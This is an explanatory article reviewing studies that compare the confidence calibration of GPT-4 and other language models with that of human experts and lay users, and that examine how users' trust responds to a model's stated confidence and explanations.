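Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want every benchmark result to include a calibration score and every major leaderboard to have a column for that score. Scale Labs' leaderboard already has this column, but it gives no figure for two entries, including the recent Sonnet 5.5. A column for mean confidence would also let readers see whether a model's calibration error fell because its confidence changed or because it got more questions right.

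## What comparisons of GPT-4 with people and experts measured

No published study appears to calculate ECE for both GPT-4 and qualified experts on the same questions. Writers who call one side better calibrated rely on studies that measured something similar. In some of these, the experts pressed a buzzer or wrote "likely" instead of giving a probability. Others used members of the public, tested a different model, or scored the probabilities in a way that mixes calibration with knowledge.

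### Deciding when to answer

The most direct evidence that people are better calibrated comes from *GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a set of 243 quiz questions. Each question has at least five sentences of clues to the same answer, ordered from hardest to easiest. A moderator reads the clues aloud, and either team can buzz in with an answer at any point. A right answer earns 10 points and an early wrong one loses 5, so a team should buzz as soon as it is confident enough. Seventeen teams of experienced quiz players played 93 matches, 55 of them against GPT-4, GPT-4o or a much smaller model, Mistral-7B-Instruct.

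GPT-4 and GPT-4o buzzed with wrong answers much more often than the human teams did. For most of the question, GPT-4 also had fewer correct buzzes per match than half of the human teams. In a separate survey, 15 players gave a guess after each clue and said whether they would buzz. About three quarters of them were less accurate than the best models for most of the question, so lack of knowledge does not seem to explain the models' worse buzzing. When their guess was right, players were usually more than 50% likely to buzz, while models were less than 45% likely.

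The players were therefore better at deciding when to answer, but their buzzes don't provide an ECE because each one shows only that a player's confidence has passed some unknown level. Sung and colleagues report an ECE for GPT-4 of 0.259 with stated confidence and 0.388 with token probabilities, but none for the players. The models' buzzes also depended on a threshold that the researchers chose using older quiz questions, which were not written to mislead models. Some of the early wrong answers may have come from a threshold that was too low for the new questions.

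The questions put the models at a disadvantage. The writers could see GPT-3.5's guesses as they worked and revised the clues until it kept guessing wrong at least up to the second-to-last sentence. The instructions they received encouraged clues that led it to confident wrong guesses. GPT-4 comes from the same developer and probably shares some of GPT-3.5's weaknesses. Nobody revised the questions in the same way to make people overconfident.

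Sung and colleagues also propose their own measure, CalScore, which takes people's performance into account:

CalScore = 1 − r( average over the clues of (1 − h_t) · g_t · c_t )

Here c_t is the model's confidence after clue t, and g_t is 1 if its guess is right and −1 if it is wrong. h_t is the estimated probability that a human team has answered correctly by that clue, and r rescales the average to between 0 and 1. Lower scores are better.

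A perfectly calibrated model can have a poor CalScore. If the human term is left out and r is a linear rescaling, only a model that is always certain and always right scores zero. A model that is right 60% of the time, always with a confidence of 0.60, has an ECE of zero, but its average g·c is 0.6 × 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.12, which r rescales to 0.56, so its CalScore is 0.44.

All six models in the main results scored worse with the human term than without it. For GPT-4's stated confidence, the score rose from 0.584 to 0.588. Sung and colleagues take this as a sign that the models are especially badly calibrated compared with people. But the term gives less weight to late clues, which come when people have often already answered and models are most likely to be right. It would therefore raise the models' scores even if the people were badly calibrated.

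The results also varied too much among human teams and among models to support the general claim that people are better calibrated than models. The best quarter of the human teams had a rate of correct buzzes more than twice that of the best model. GPT-4's ratio of correct to wrong buzzes was worse than the players' in every subject, while GPT-4o's was slightly better in every subject.

### Confidence that is not a probability

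BrainBench tests the ability to predict the results of neuroscience studies. Each item shows two versions of a journal abstract, one original and one with altered results, and the task is to pick the original. In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024) analysed 503 answers from 171 neuroscientists. GPT-4 wrote the altered abstracts for these items, but the models tested were three versions of Meta's Llama 2.

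The neuroscientists rated their confidence on a slider from 1 to 100. For Llama 2, the researchers measured confidence as the difference in *perplexity* between the two abstracts. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, and the abstract with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice. Neither measure of confidence is a probability. A slider position of 30 can't sensibly mean a 30% chance of being right, because guessing between two abstracts would be right half the time, and a difference in perplexity can be larger than 1.

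Yáñez and colleagues describe both the models and the neuroscientists as well calibrated because their accuracy rose with their confidence, but this pattern shows discrimination rather than calibration. The discrimination was useful, since adding a neuroscientist's judgement to any combination of the models, weighted by confidence, made the combination more accurate, even though the models alone were slightly more accurate than the neuroscientists. The study cannot show whether either group's confidence matched how often it was right, and it provides no evidence about GPT-4's confidence.

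In *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024) measured radiologists' ECE from the words in their reports. They collected 2,662 pairs of chest X-ray and CT reports from Brigham and Women's Hospital, with the two scans in each pair taken within 12 hours of each other. They treated a phrase in the X-ray report, such as "likely pneumonia", as the radiologist's forecast, and used the CT report as the correct answer because CT scans show more detail.

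The researchers converted phrases into numbers using a survey in which 142 radiologists said what each phrase meant to them. People disagree about such phrases, so the researchers gave each one a distribution of probabilities instead of a single value. If 40% of the distribution for "likely" falls between 0.7 and 0.8, for example, each use of the word counts as 0.4 of an answer in that interval. They then calculated ECE in the usual way, with 100 bins.

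The radiologists' calibration varied by condition and by individual. They were generally underconfident about common findings such as atelectasis (a partial collapse of the lung) and overconfident about more ambiguous ones such as infection. Conditions were present more often than their use of "possibly" implied and less often than their use of "likely" implied. Some of the measured error may come from the language model that extracted the phrases. In a check of 150 samples, the model was right about 97% of the time on X-ray reports and 91% on CT reports.

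The same paper reports ECEs for GPT-4o, but on science exam questions and TruthfulQA, so a comparison with the radiologists would mostly reflect the difference between the tasks. GPT-4o's result also depended on who defined the phrases. On the science questions, its ECE was 0.20 when the phrases' meanings came from a survey of people, and 0.11 when GPT-4o supplied both the phrases and their meanings. Wang and colleagues interpreted the radiologists' phrases using meanings given by other radiologists, so even a comparison on the same X-rays would need to use the same meanings for both GPT-4o and the radiologists.

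### Clinicians and the probability of disease

Rodman, Buckley and colleagues (2023) did ask GPT-4 and medical professionals for probabilities in the same cases, in *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*. The professionals' estimates came from a survey from 2018 and 2019 of 553 US practitioners, including 290 doctors in training and 202 senior doctors. In four cases, the respondents estimated the probability of a disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. In a fifth, hypothetical case, they estimated only the two probabilities after the test. The researchers gave GPT-4 the cases 100 times.

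They scored each estimate by its distance from a reference probability based on medical research. The table gives the mean distance in percentage points.

| Case | Clinicians, positive test | GPT-4, positive test | Clinicians, negative test | GPT-4, negative test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 38.4 | 38.5 | 39.5 | 10.7 |
| Breast cancer | 47.5 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 0.2 |
| Reduced blood flow to the heart | 56.2 | 56.5 | 8.6 | 4.0 |
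| Bacteria in the urine without symptoms | 62.2 | 87.8 | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Hypothetical test | 74.4 | 0.04 | 22.9 | 0 |

GPT-4 had a smaller error than the clinicians in every case, both before testing and after a negative result. After a positive result, it did much better in two cases, about the same in two and worse in one. In the case where it did worse, the question described the patient as having a urinary tract infection. GPT-4 seems to have accepted this, while some clinicians noticed that it was wrong. The hypothetical test was a basic statistics problem whose answer was 2%. GPT-4 answered it correctly, but the typical clinician answered 95%.

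These errors differ from calibration errors because they measure each estimate's distance from a reference probability. Estimates that are too high for one patient and too low for another both add to the total, whereas in a calibration error they can cancel. Distance is therefore a stricter test of each estimate, but 14 probabilities from five cases are far too few for a reliability diagram.

The measure also penalises disagreement among the clinicians. For the patient with bacteria in the urine, the reference probability before testing was at most 1%. The clinicians' median estimate of 20% was closer to this than GPT-4's 26%, but their mean error was larger, at 32 percentage points compared with 26. Half of GPT-4's estimates were between 20% and 30%, while the middle half of the clinicians' ran from 10% to 50%. GPT-4's estimates would be expected to vary less, since they came from a hundred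 runs of one model and the clinicians' came from 553 different people. Rodman and colleagues think this narrower spread probably explains GPT-4's advantage in such cases.

### Comparisons with members of the public

Many claims about "human" calibration rest on studies of people recruited online. For example, Steyvers and Peters cite an early version of *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) when they write that people and language models are both overconfident on the same task. Participants in that paper's studies predicted American football results and Oscar winners, identified drawings and answered trivia questions, and none of the studies recruited experts.

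In the drawing and trivia studies, people and models estimated how many items they would get right, did the task, and then estimated how many they had got right. Cash and colleagues define calibration error as the absolute difference between a participant's estimate and actual score, averaged over participants. For a model, each run of the whole task counts as a participant. The last two columns give this error.

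| Task and participants | Right | Estimate before | Estimate after | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 drawings, people | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 | 2.95 | 2.36 |
| 20 drawings, GPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 | 1.47 | 3.67 |
| 22 trivia questions, people | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 | 3.51 | 3.72 |
| 22 trivia questions, GPT-4o | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 | 3.39 | 3.42 |
| 22 trivia questions, Claude Haiku 3.5 | 13.2 | 14.8 | 13.7 | 2.50 | 2.07 |
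| 30 questions on one university, people | 15.5 | 18.0 | 16.7 | 4.84 | 4.28 |
| 30 questions on one university, GPT-4o | 16.3 | 22.7 | 22.9 | 6.39 | 6.62 |
| 30 questions on one university, Claude Haiku 3.5 | 14.1 | 18.0 | 17.5 | 3.98 | 3.64 |

GPT-4 was better calibrated than people before it saw the drawings and worse afterwards. It identified about as many drawings as people did, but then raised its estimate by almost three, while people lowered theirs slightly. The university's news article, Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, reports that only the humans appeared able to adjust their expectations. That claim is too broad. It fits the drawing game and GPT-4o's trivia results, but Claude Haiku 3.5 also lowered its estimates in both trivia studies, and its error fell each time. When people lowered their estimates on the 22 two-option trivia questions, they ended up expecting fewer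 right answers than guessing would produce, and their error did not improve.

An estimated total score allows one comparison of confidence with accuracy per participant, whereas ECE compares them at each level of confidence. Cash and colleagues also collected confidence ratings for every item and used them to calculate AUROC. In the drawing game, AUROC was 0.79 for people and 0.76 for GPT-4, a difference that could be due to chance. On the 22 trivia questions, it was 0.50 for people and 0.57 for GPT-4o, so people's confidence on those questions did not distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones.

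In the football study, people predicted 60.6% of games correctly and estimated their accuracy at 58.7% on average, a gap of about 2 points. The average person's estimate was off by 15.7 points, but overestimates and underestimates mostly cancelled out in the group average. Much of that 15.7-point error is due to chance. Someone who predicts 15 games, with a 60% chance of being right on each, will be off by about 10 points on average even if they estimate that chance perfectly.

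Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, come closer to a fair comparison. They generated yes-or-no questions by combining facts from Wikidata, an online database, so that models were unlikely to have seen the questions in training. Five models answered a checked set of 2,000 questions, and each of 545 people answered ten from the same set. Both the models and the people gave a probability that each answer was right, and the payment rule rewarded people for reporting it honestly.

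| | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 66% | 70% | 4 points |
| GPT-4o | 68% | 94% | 26 points |
| OpenAI's o1 | 81% | 96% | 15 points |

GPT-4o and the people were about equally accurate, so the 22-point difference in overconfidence must come from their confidence. Sun and colleagues do not report ECE, but it can't be smaller than average overconfidence, so it must be at least 0.26 for GPT-4o and 0.04 for people. People gave almost 35% of their answers a confidence of 50%, and 54% of those answers were right. This underconfidence cancels some of their overconfidence elsewhere in the average. If those answers have their own bin, ECE counts both, which raises the minimum for people to about 0.07.

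When people and GPT-4o were certain, both were right about 80% of the time, so they were about equally overconfident. Across the full set of 10,000 generated questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about 25 points for every 10-point drop in its confidence, so it was more overconfident when it was less sure. People's accuracy fell by only about 5 points for every 10-point drop, and their overconfidence disappeared as their confidence approached 50%. This is good evidence that GPT-4o was worse calibrated than ordinary people on these questions, but it does not show how either would compare with specialists. The 4-point figure for people is again a group average.

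### Forecasting scores and calibration

Claims about GPT-4 and human experts also often come from forecasting tournaments. In 2023 Schoenegger and Park entered GPT-4 in a tournament on Metaculus, a forecasting website. GPT-4 had a Brier score of 0.20, and the human forecasters had 0.07. GPT-4 did only slightly better than the 0.25 a forecaster would have scored by giving every event a probability of 50%.

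The Brier score depends on discrimination as well as calibration, so this gap of 0.13 is not a calibration gap. Suppose three forecasters each predict 100 events, of which 50 happen. Each forecaster gives one probability to half the events and another to the rest.

| Forecaster | First 50 forecasts | Events that happened | Other 50 forecasts | Events that happened | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
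| X | 92% | 46 | 8% | 4 | 0 | 0.07 |
| Y | 72% | 36 | 28% | 14 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Z | 56% | 46 | 44% | 4 | 0.36 | 0.20 |

X has the same Brier score as the human forecasters, and Y has the same score as GPT-4. Both are perfectly calibrated, but X is better at telling which events will happen. Z is as good as X at telling which events will happen and which won't, but it gives probabilities much too close to 50%. Y would need more information or better judgement to match X, while Z could do so by moving its probabilities further from 50%. We cannot tell from the tournament's two Brier scores whether GPT-4 was more like Y or Z.

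The gap is also out of date for AI systems in general. ForecastBench, an ongoing test of AI forecasting, compares systems with *superforecasters*, people with exceptionally good forecasting records. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. The top system, from Cassi AI, searches for current information and combines the forecasts of several models. It was the first system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets.

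The tests found no statistically significant difference between the AI systems and the superforecasters, but this does not show that they are equal. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi AI's system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026. Its announcement ranks overall accuracy but gives no calibration results, so it does not show that the AI systems and superforecasters are equally well calibrated.

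### What a fair comparison requires

A fair comparison of calibration must give people and models the same questions, and those questions must not have been chosen because one side fails on them. GRACE does not meet the second condition, because its question writers worked against GPT-3.5. A test full of the "deceptive" questions that psychologists have used, which most people confidently get wrong, would be unfair to people.

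The people and the model being compared should also have similar accuracy, because the hard-easy effect can otherwise look like a difference in calibration. On the questions used by Sun and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o had almost the same mean confidence, 95% and 94%. But GPT-3.5 got 35% right, so it was overconfident by 60 points, compared with 26 for GPT-4o. Comparing people with GPT-3.5 would mainly have shown that people knew more of the answers.

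People and models also need the same response scale and the same instructions about what the numbers mean. Boie and colleagues warn that models express certainty differently, so differences in their stated confidence may partly reflect how they express it. The same problem arises when comparing a person with a model, and it is worse when one gives a percentage and the other presses a buzzer.

Chance error raises ECE more when a test has fewer answers. Suppose a perfectly calibrated expert answers 40 questions, ten each at confidences of 0.55, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.85, and each level has its own bin. Chance alone would give the expert an average ECE of about 0.11. A perfectly calibrated model that answered 4,000 questions, 1,000 at each level, would average about 0.01. A reader could easily mistake this difference for a large advantage in the model's calibration.

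The ranking can even be reversed. If the model's confidence is always 5 percentage points too high, its true ECE is 0.05.

| Answerer | True ECE | Answers | Average measured ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0 | 40 | 0.11 |
| Calibrated model | 0 | 4,000 | 0.01 |
| Overconfident model | 0.05 | 4,000 | 0.05 |
| Overconfident model | 0.05 | 40 | 0.11 |

With 4,000 answers, the overconfident model seems to have less than half the expert's calibration error. With 40 answers each, their average errors are about the same, so giving the model a shorter test makes the comparison fair but can't detect the real difference. Reducing the expert's chance error to about 0.02 would take more than 1,000 answers. Few experts would agree to answer that many questions, so a researcher would probably need to test many experts and correct each result for chance error before averaging.

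Combining the experts' forecasts into one would not solve the problem, because a crowd's calibration can differ from that of its members. Suppose an event happens half the time, and two forecasters use separate evidence about it. Each forecasts either 70% or 30% and is perfectly calibrated. When both say 70%, the two pieces of evidence support each other, and the event happens about 84% of the time. Their average forecast is still 70%, which is 14 points too low. When both say 30%, the average is too high by the same amount.

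The two forecasters each have an ECE of zero, but because they agree 58% of the time, their average forecast has an ECE of about 0.08. The average still has a better Brier score, 0.19 compared with 0.21 for each forecaster. A model could therefore be better calibrated than a crowd's average forecast even if every person in the crowd is better calibrated than the model.

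## When users are more confident in a model than it is

In the studies above, people answered the questions themselves. A chatbot user instead has to judge how likely the model's answer is to be right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Mark Steyvers and colleagues compared users' confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. They found that the model's confidence usually tracked its accuracy better, and they call this difference the *calibration gap*. Their *discrimination gap* is the matching difference in how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

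Both gaps concern confidence in the same answers. The users were members of the public judging what a model had written, so the results can't show whether GPT-4 is better or worse calibrated than an expert.

### How the experiments worked

The two main experiments had 301 participants. According to UC Irvine (2025), the researchers' university, they were native English speakers in the US with a median age of 34. Each participant judged 40 answers from one of three models. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, while gpt-4o-mini gave short answers to trivia questions. The paper labels this third model GPT-4o, which is a larger model.

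Participants read each answer with the model's explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was correct. On the multiple-choice questions, they also chose their own answer.

The researchers measured the models' confidence using token probabilities. For multiple-choice questions, they used the probability of the chosen letter, and for trivia questions, a version of P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being correct.

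The researchers also chose the questions so that the model's confidence was spread evenly over its range. As a result, answers the model was unsure of made up a far larger share than they do on the full tests. GPT-3.5 got 52% of the selected questions right, compared with 63% of all MMLU questions. In the GPT-4o condition, accuracy was 63% on the selected trivia questions and 85% on a larger sample.

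The ECEs therefore do not show how well calibrated the models or their users would be on the full tests. For example, a user who gave every trivia answer a confidence of 0.75 would be overconfident by 12 points on the selected questions but underconfident by 10 points on the larger sample.

### The size of the two gaps

The table compares each model's confidence with its users' confidence. "Matched wording" means that the explanation expressed more certainty when the model's confidence was higher.

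| Model | Measure | Model's confidence | Users, default explanation | Users, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | ECE | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| PaLM 2 | ECE | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| GPT-4o | ECE | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| GPT-3.5 | AUROC | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | AUROC | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o | AUROC | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

With default explanations, the calibration gap was 0.160 for GPT-3.5 and 0.137 for PaLM 2. Most of the users' error on these multiple-choice questions was overconfidence. Their confidence separated correct from incorrect answers only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.6 for all three models. The models' token probabilities helped show which answers were more likely to be wrong, but the explanations gave users little of that information.

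The gap for GPT-4o was only 0.024, which could easily be due to chance with 336 questions. Users and the model can also differ in confidence even when the calibration gap is near zero. On trivia, the model was somewhat underconfident, while at least half of its users' error was overconfidence. The figure of at least half comes from a second measure in the paper, which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy and multiplies each difference by the bin's confidence. This measure was 0.084 for users. Multiplying by a number below 1 can only shrink a difference, so overconfident bins must account for at least 0.084 of the users' ECE of 0.165.

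Participants who thought they knew a subject were no better at judging the model's answers. For GPT-3.5, those who expected to get more than half of the questions on a topic right had an ECE of 0.289, compared with 0.292 for the others. Self-rated knowledge is a poor measure of expertise, so specialists might still do better.

### Matching the words to the confidence

To test whether wording could narrow the gaps, the researchers had each model write explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Participants' confidence rose with each level of stated certainty, whichever model had written the explanation. UC Irvine's announcement says this wording was linked to the model's internal confidence, but participants saw all three levels regardless of how confident the model was.

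After collecting the judgements, the researchers simulated a link between the wording of an answer and the model's confidence in it. For GPT-3.5, they assigned "not sure" to answers with a confidence up to 0.65, "somewhat sure" to those up to 0.75, and "sure" to the rest. They then kept only the judgements in which the participant had seen the assigned wording. Users' ECE fell for all three models and their AUROC rose.

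These improvements are probably somewhat too large, because the researchers chose the two thresholds to give good results on the same judgements they used to measure the improvements. Averaged over every pair of thresholds they tried, GPT-3.5's users had an ECE of 0.203 and an AUROC of 0.649, which leaves only a little more than half of each improvement over default explanations. A further experiment with 81 people, in which the models rewrote their default explanations to sound either more sure or less sure, gave similar results to the main experiment, with ECEs of 0.158 for GPT-3.5's users and 0.195 for PaLM 2's.

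In the GPT-4o condition, users who saw matched wording were better calibrated than the model, with an ECE of 0.111 against 0.141. This was possible because users read a phrase instead of the model's number and chose their own probability, which could be closer to the truth than the model's underconfident one. Most of their remaining error was probably underconfidence too.

Better calibration did not lead to better answers on the multiple-choice questions. Participants agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Wording that matched the model's confidence helped them see which answers were doubtful, but they didn't know the right ones. A user who can look things up could benefit more from the warning.

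### Longer explanations

Across the three models, participants also had the most confidence in long explanations, less in short ones, and the least in a version that stated only the answer and how sure the model was. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words, the short ones had a median of 34, and the answer-only version had about nine. The extra text did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones, as mean AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the answer-only version.

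Steyvers and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that RLHF may be partly responsible. People tend to prefer detailed answers, so training on their preferences could produce explanations that are more convincing than the model's confidence justifies.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports a newer experiment that examined what the explanation argues. High-school graduates saw hard exam problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. Half of the answers were wrong. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's accuracy figures.

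| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

The data only partly support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments on both sides help. Participants who saw the full reasoning accepted many more right answers and hardly any more wrong ones, and their overall accuracy was 60%, the same as for participants who saw arguments on both sides. Each group had only 25 people, so the differences in how many wrong answers they accepted could be due to chance.

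### Confident wording in other languages

Matching a model's wording to its confidence works only if readers interpret the wording as intended, and their interpretation can vary between languages. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) asked GPT-4o and two Llama models to answer MMLU questions with a phrase showing how sure they were. When GPT-4o used strong wording, such as "I am 100% sure", it was wrong 11% of the time in English and 18% in Mandarin.

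The researchers then recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. Each person saw 30 geography questions in English and 30 in the other language. For each question, they saw only the opening of a reply, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the model or look up the answer. They relied on strongly worded replies 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese.

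GPT-4o hedged much more in Japanese, where 59% of its phrases expressed weak certainty, but the same readers were more willing to rely on a hedged reply in Japanese than in English. They seem to treat hedging as less of a warning in Japanese because it is more common in that language. A developer who tuned a model's phrases to English speakers could therefore leave Japanese speakers too confident in its doubtful answers.

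Rathi and colleagues estimate how often people would rely on a strongly worded wrong answer by multiplying the rate of reliance by the rate of error. For GPT-4o, the result is 7% in English and 12% in Japanese. These estimates are rough because the two rates come from different questions. They also do not show that people rely too much on strong wording. In English, 89% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were right, compared with 81% of its answers overall, so strong wording was some evidence that an answer was right. Participants still chose to look up a third of the strongly worded answers. Whether that is too few depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how much effort a search takes.

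Replies with no confidence phrase may be a larger problem. People relied on them even more than on confidently worded replies, and models rarely express doubt unless asked.

### Confidence shown beside the answer

A chatbot can also display its confidence separately from the text. Warren, Eser and colleagues tested this in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) with 5,151 US adults who used AI at least monthly. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about plant care, physics or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was either right or clearly wrong, such as a starting dose five times too high. Some screenshots displayed high or low confidence as a label, a percentage (85% or 30%), a speech bubble or a sentence. The researchers assigned the confidence level regardless of whether the answer was right.

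Participants rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 on a five-point scale and low-confidence ones at 3.62. They also rated correct answers at 3.77 and incorrect ones at 3.62. The arbitrary confidence display therefore had about the same small effect on ratings as the answer's correctness.

Because the displayed confidence was unrelated to accuracy, the experiment can't directly show whether well-calibrated confidence helps, but it does allow a rough estimate. The two effects appeared to add, so if every right answer had carried high confidence and every wrong one low confidence, the difference in ratings would have been about 0.3 points instead of 0.15, which is a small benefit from a perfect signal. Wording had a much clearer effect in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, where participants judged 40 answers each and could compare hesitant explanations with confident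 ones. People who see a single screenshot and have nothing to decide may pay less attention.

When participants learned whether the answer was right, their trust fell by an average of 0.57 points if they had seen high confidence and 0.41 if they had seen low confidence. Warren and colleagues see this as a reason for chatbots to err on the side of caution. Part of the difference may arise because high confidence had already raised trust, so it had further to fall.

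Their interviews with eight users suggest another reason why displayed confidence may have little effect. Some took a percentage as the probability that the answer was right, which is what ECE assumes. Others thought it measured how much of the answer was accurate, or how closely the answer followed its source. One took high confidence to mean that the chatbot had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to.

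*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested how people respond to a model's own uncertainty estimates. Its 192 participants answered eight medical questions with help from gpt-4o-mini, which was wrong on half of them. A single uncertainty score for the whole response made people less confident in their own answers. Highlighting the uncertain words made them agree with the model more often, perhaps the opposite of what a designer would want. Neither display reliably improved accuracy. The study did not correct the model's estimates, even when the model was overconfident in a wrong answer, so the problem may be the estimates themselves as well as how people used them.

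Feedback seems to help more consistently. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people relied heavily on a language model's advice from the first question, 83% of the time in one experiment. When they learned the right answers as they went along, they adjusted their reliance to match the model's reliability. Most chatbot users don't get this feedback unless they check the answers themselves.
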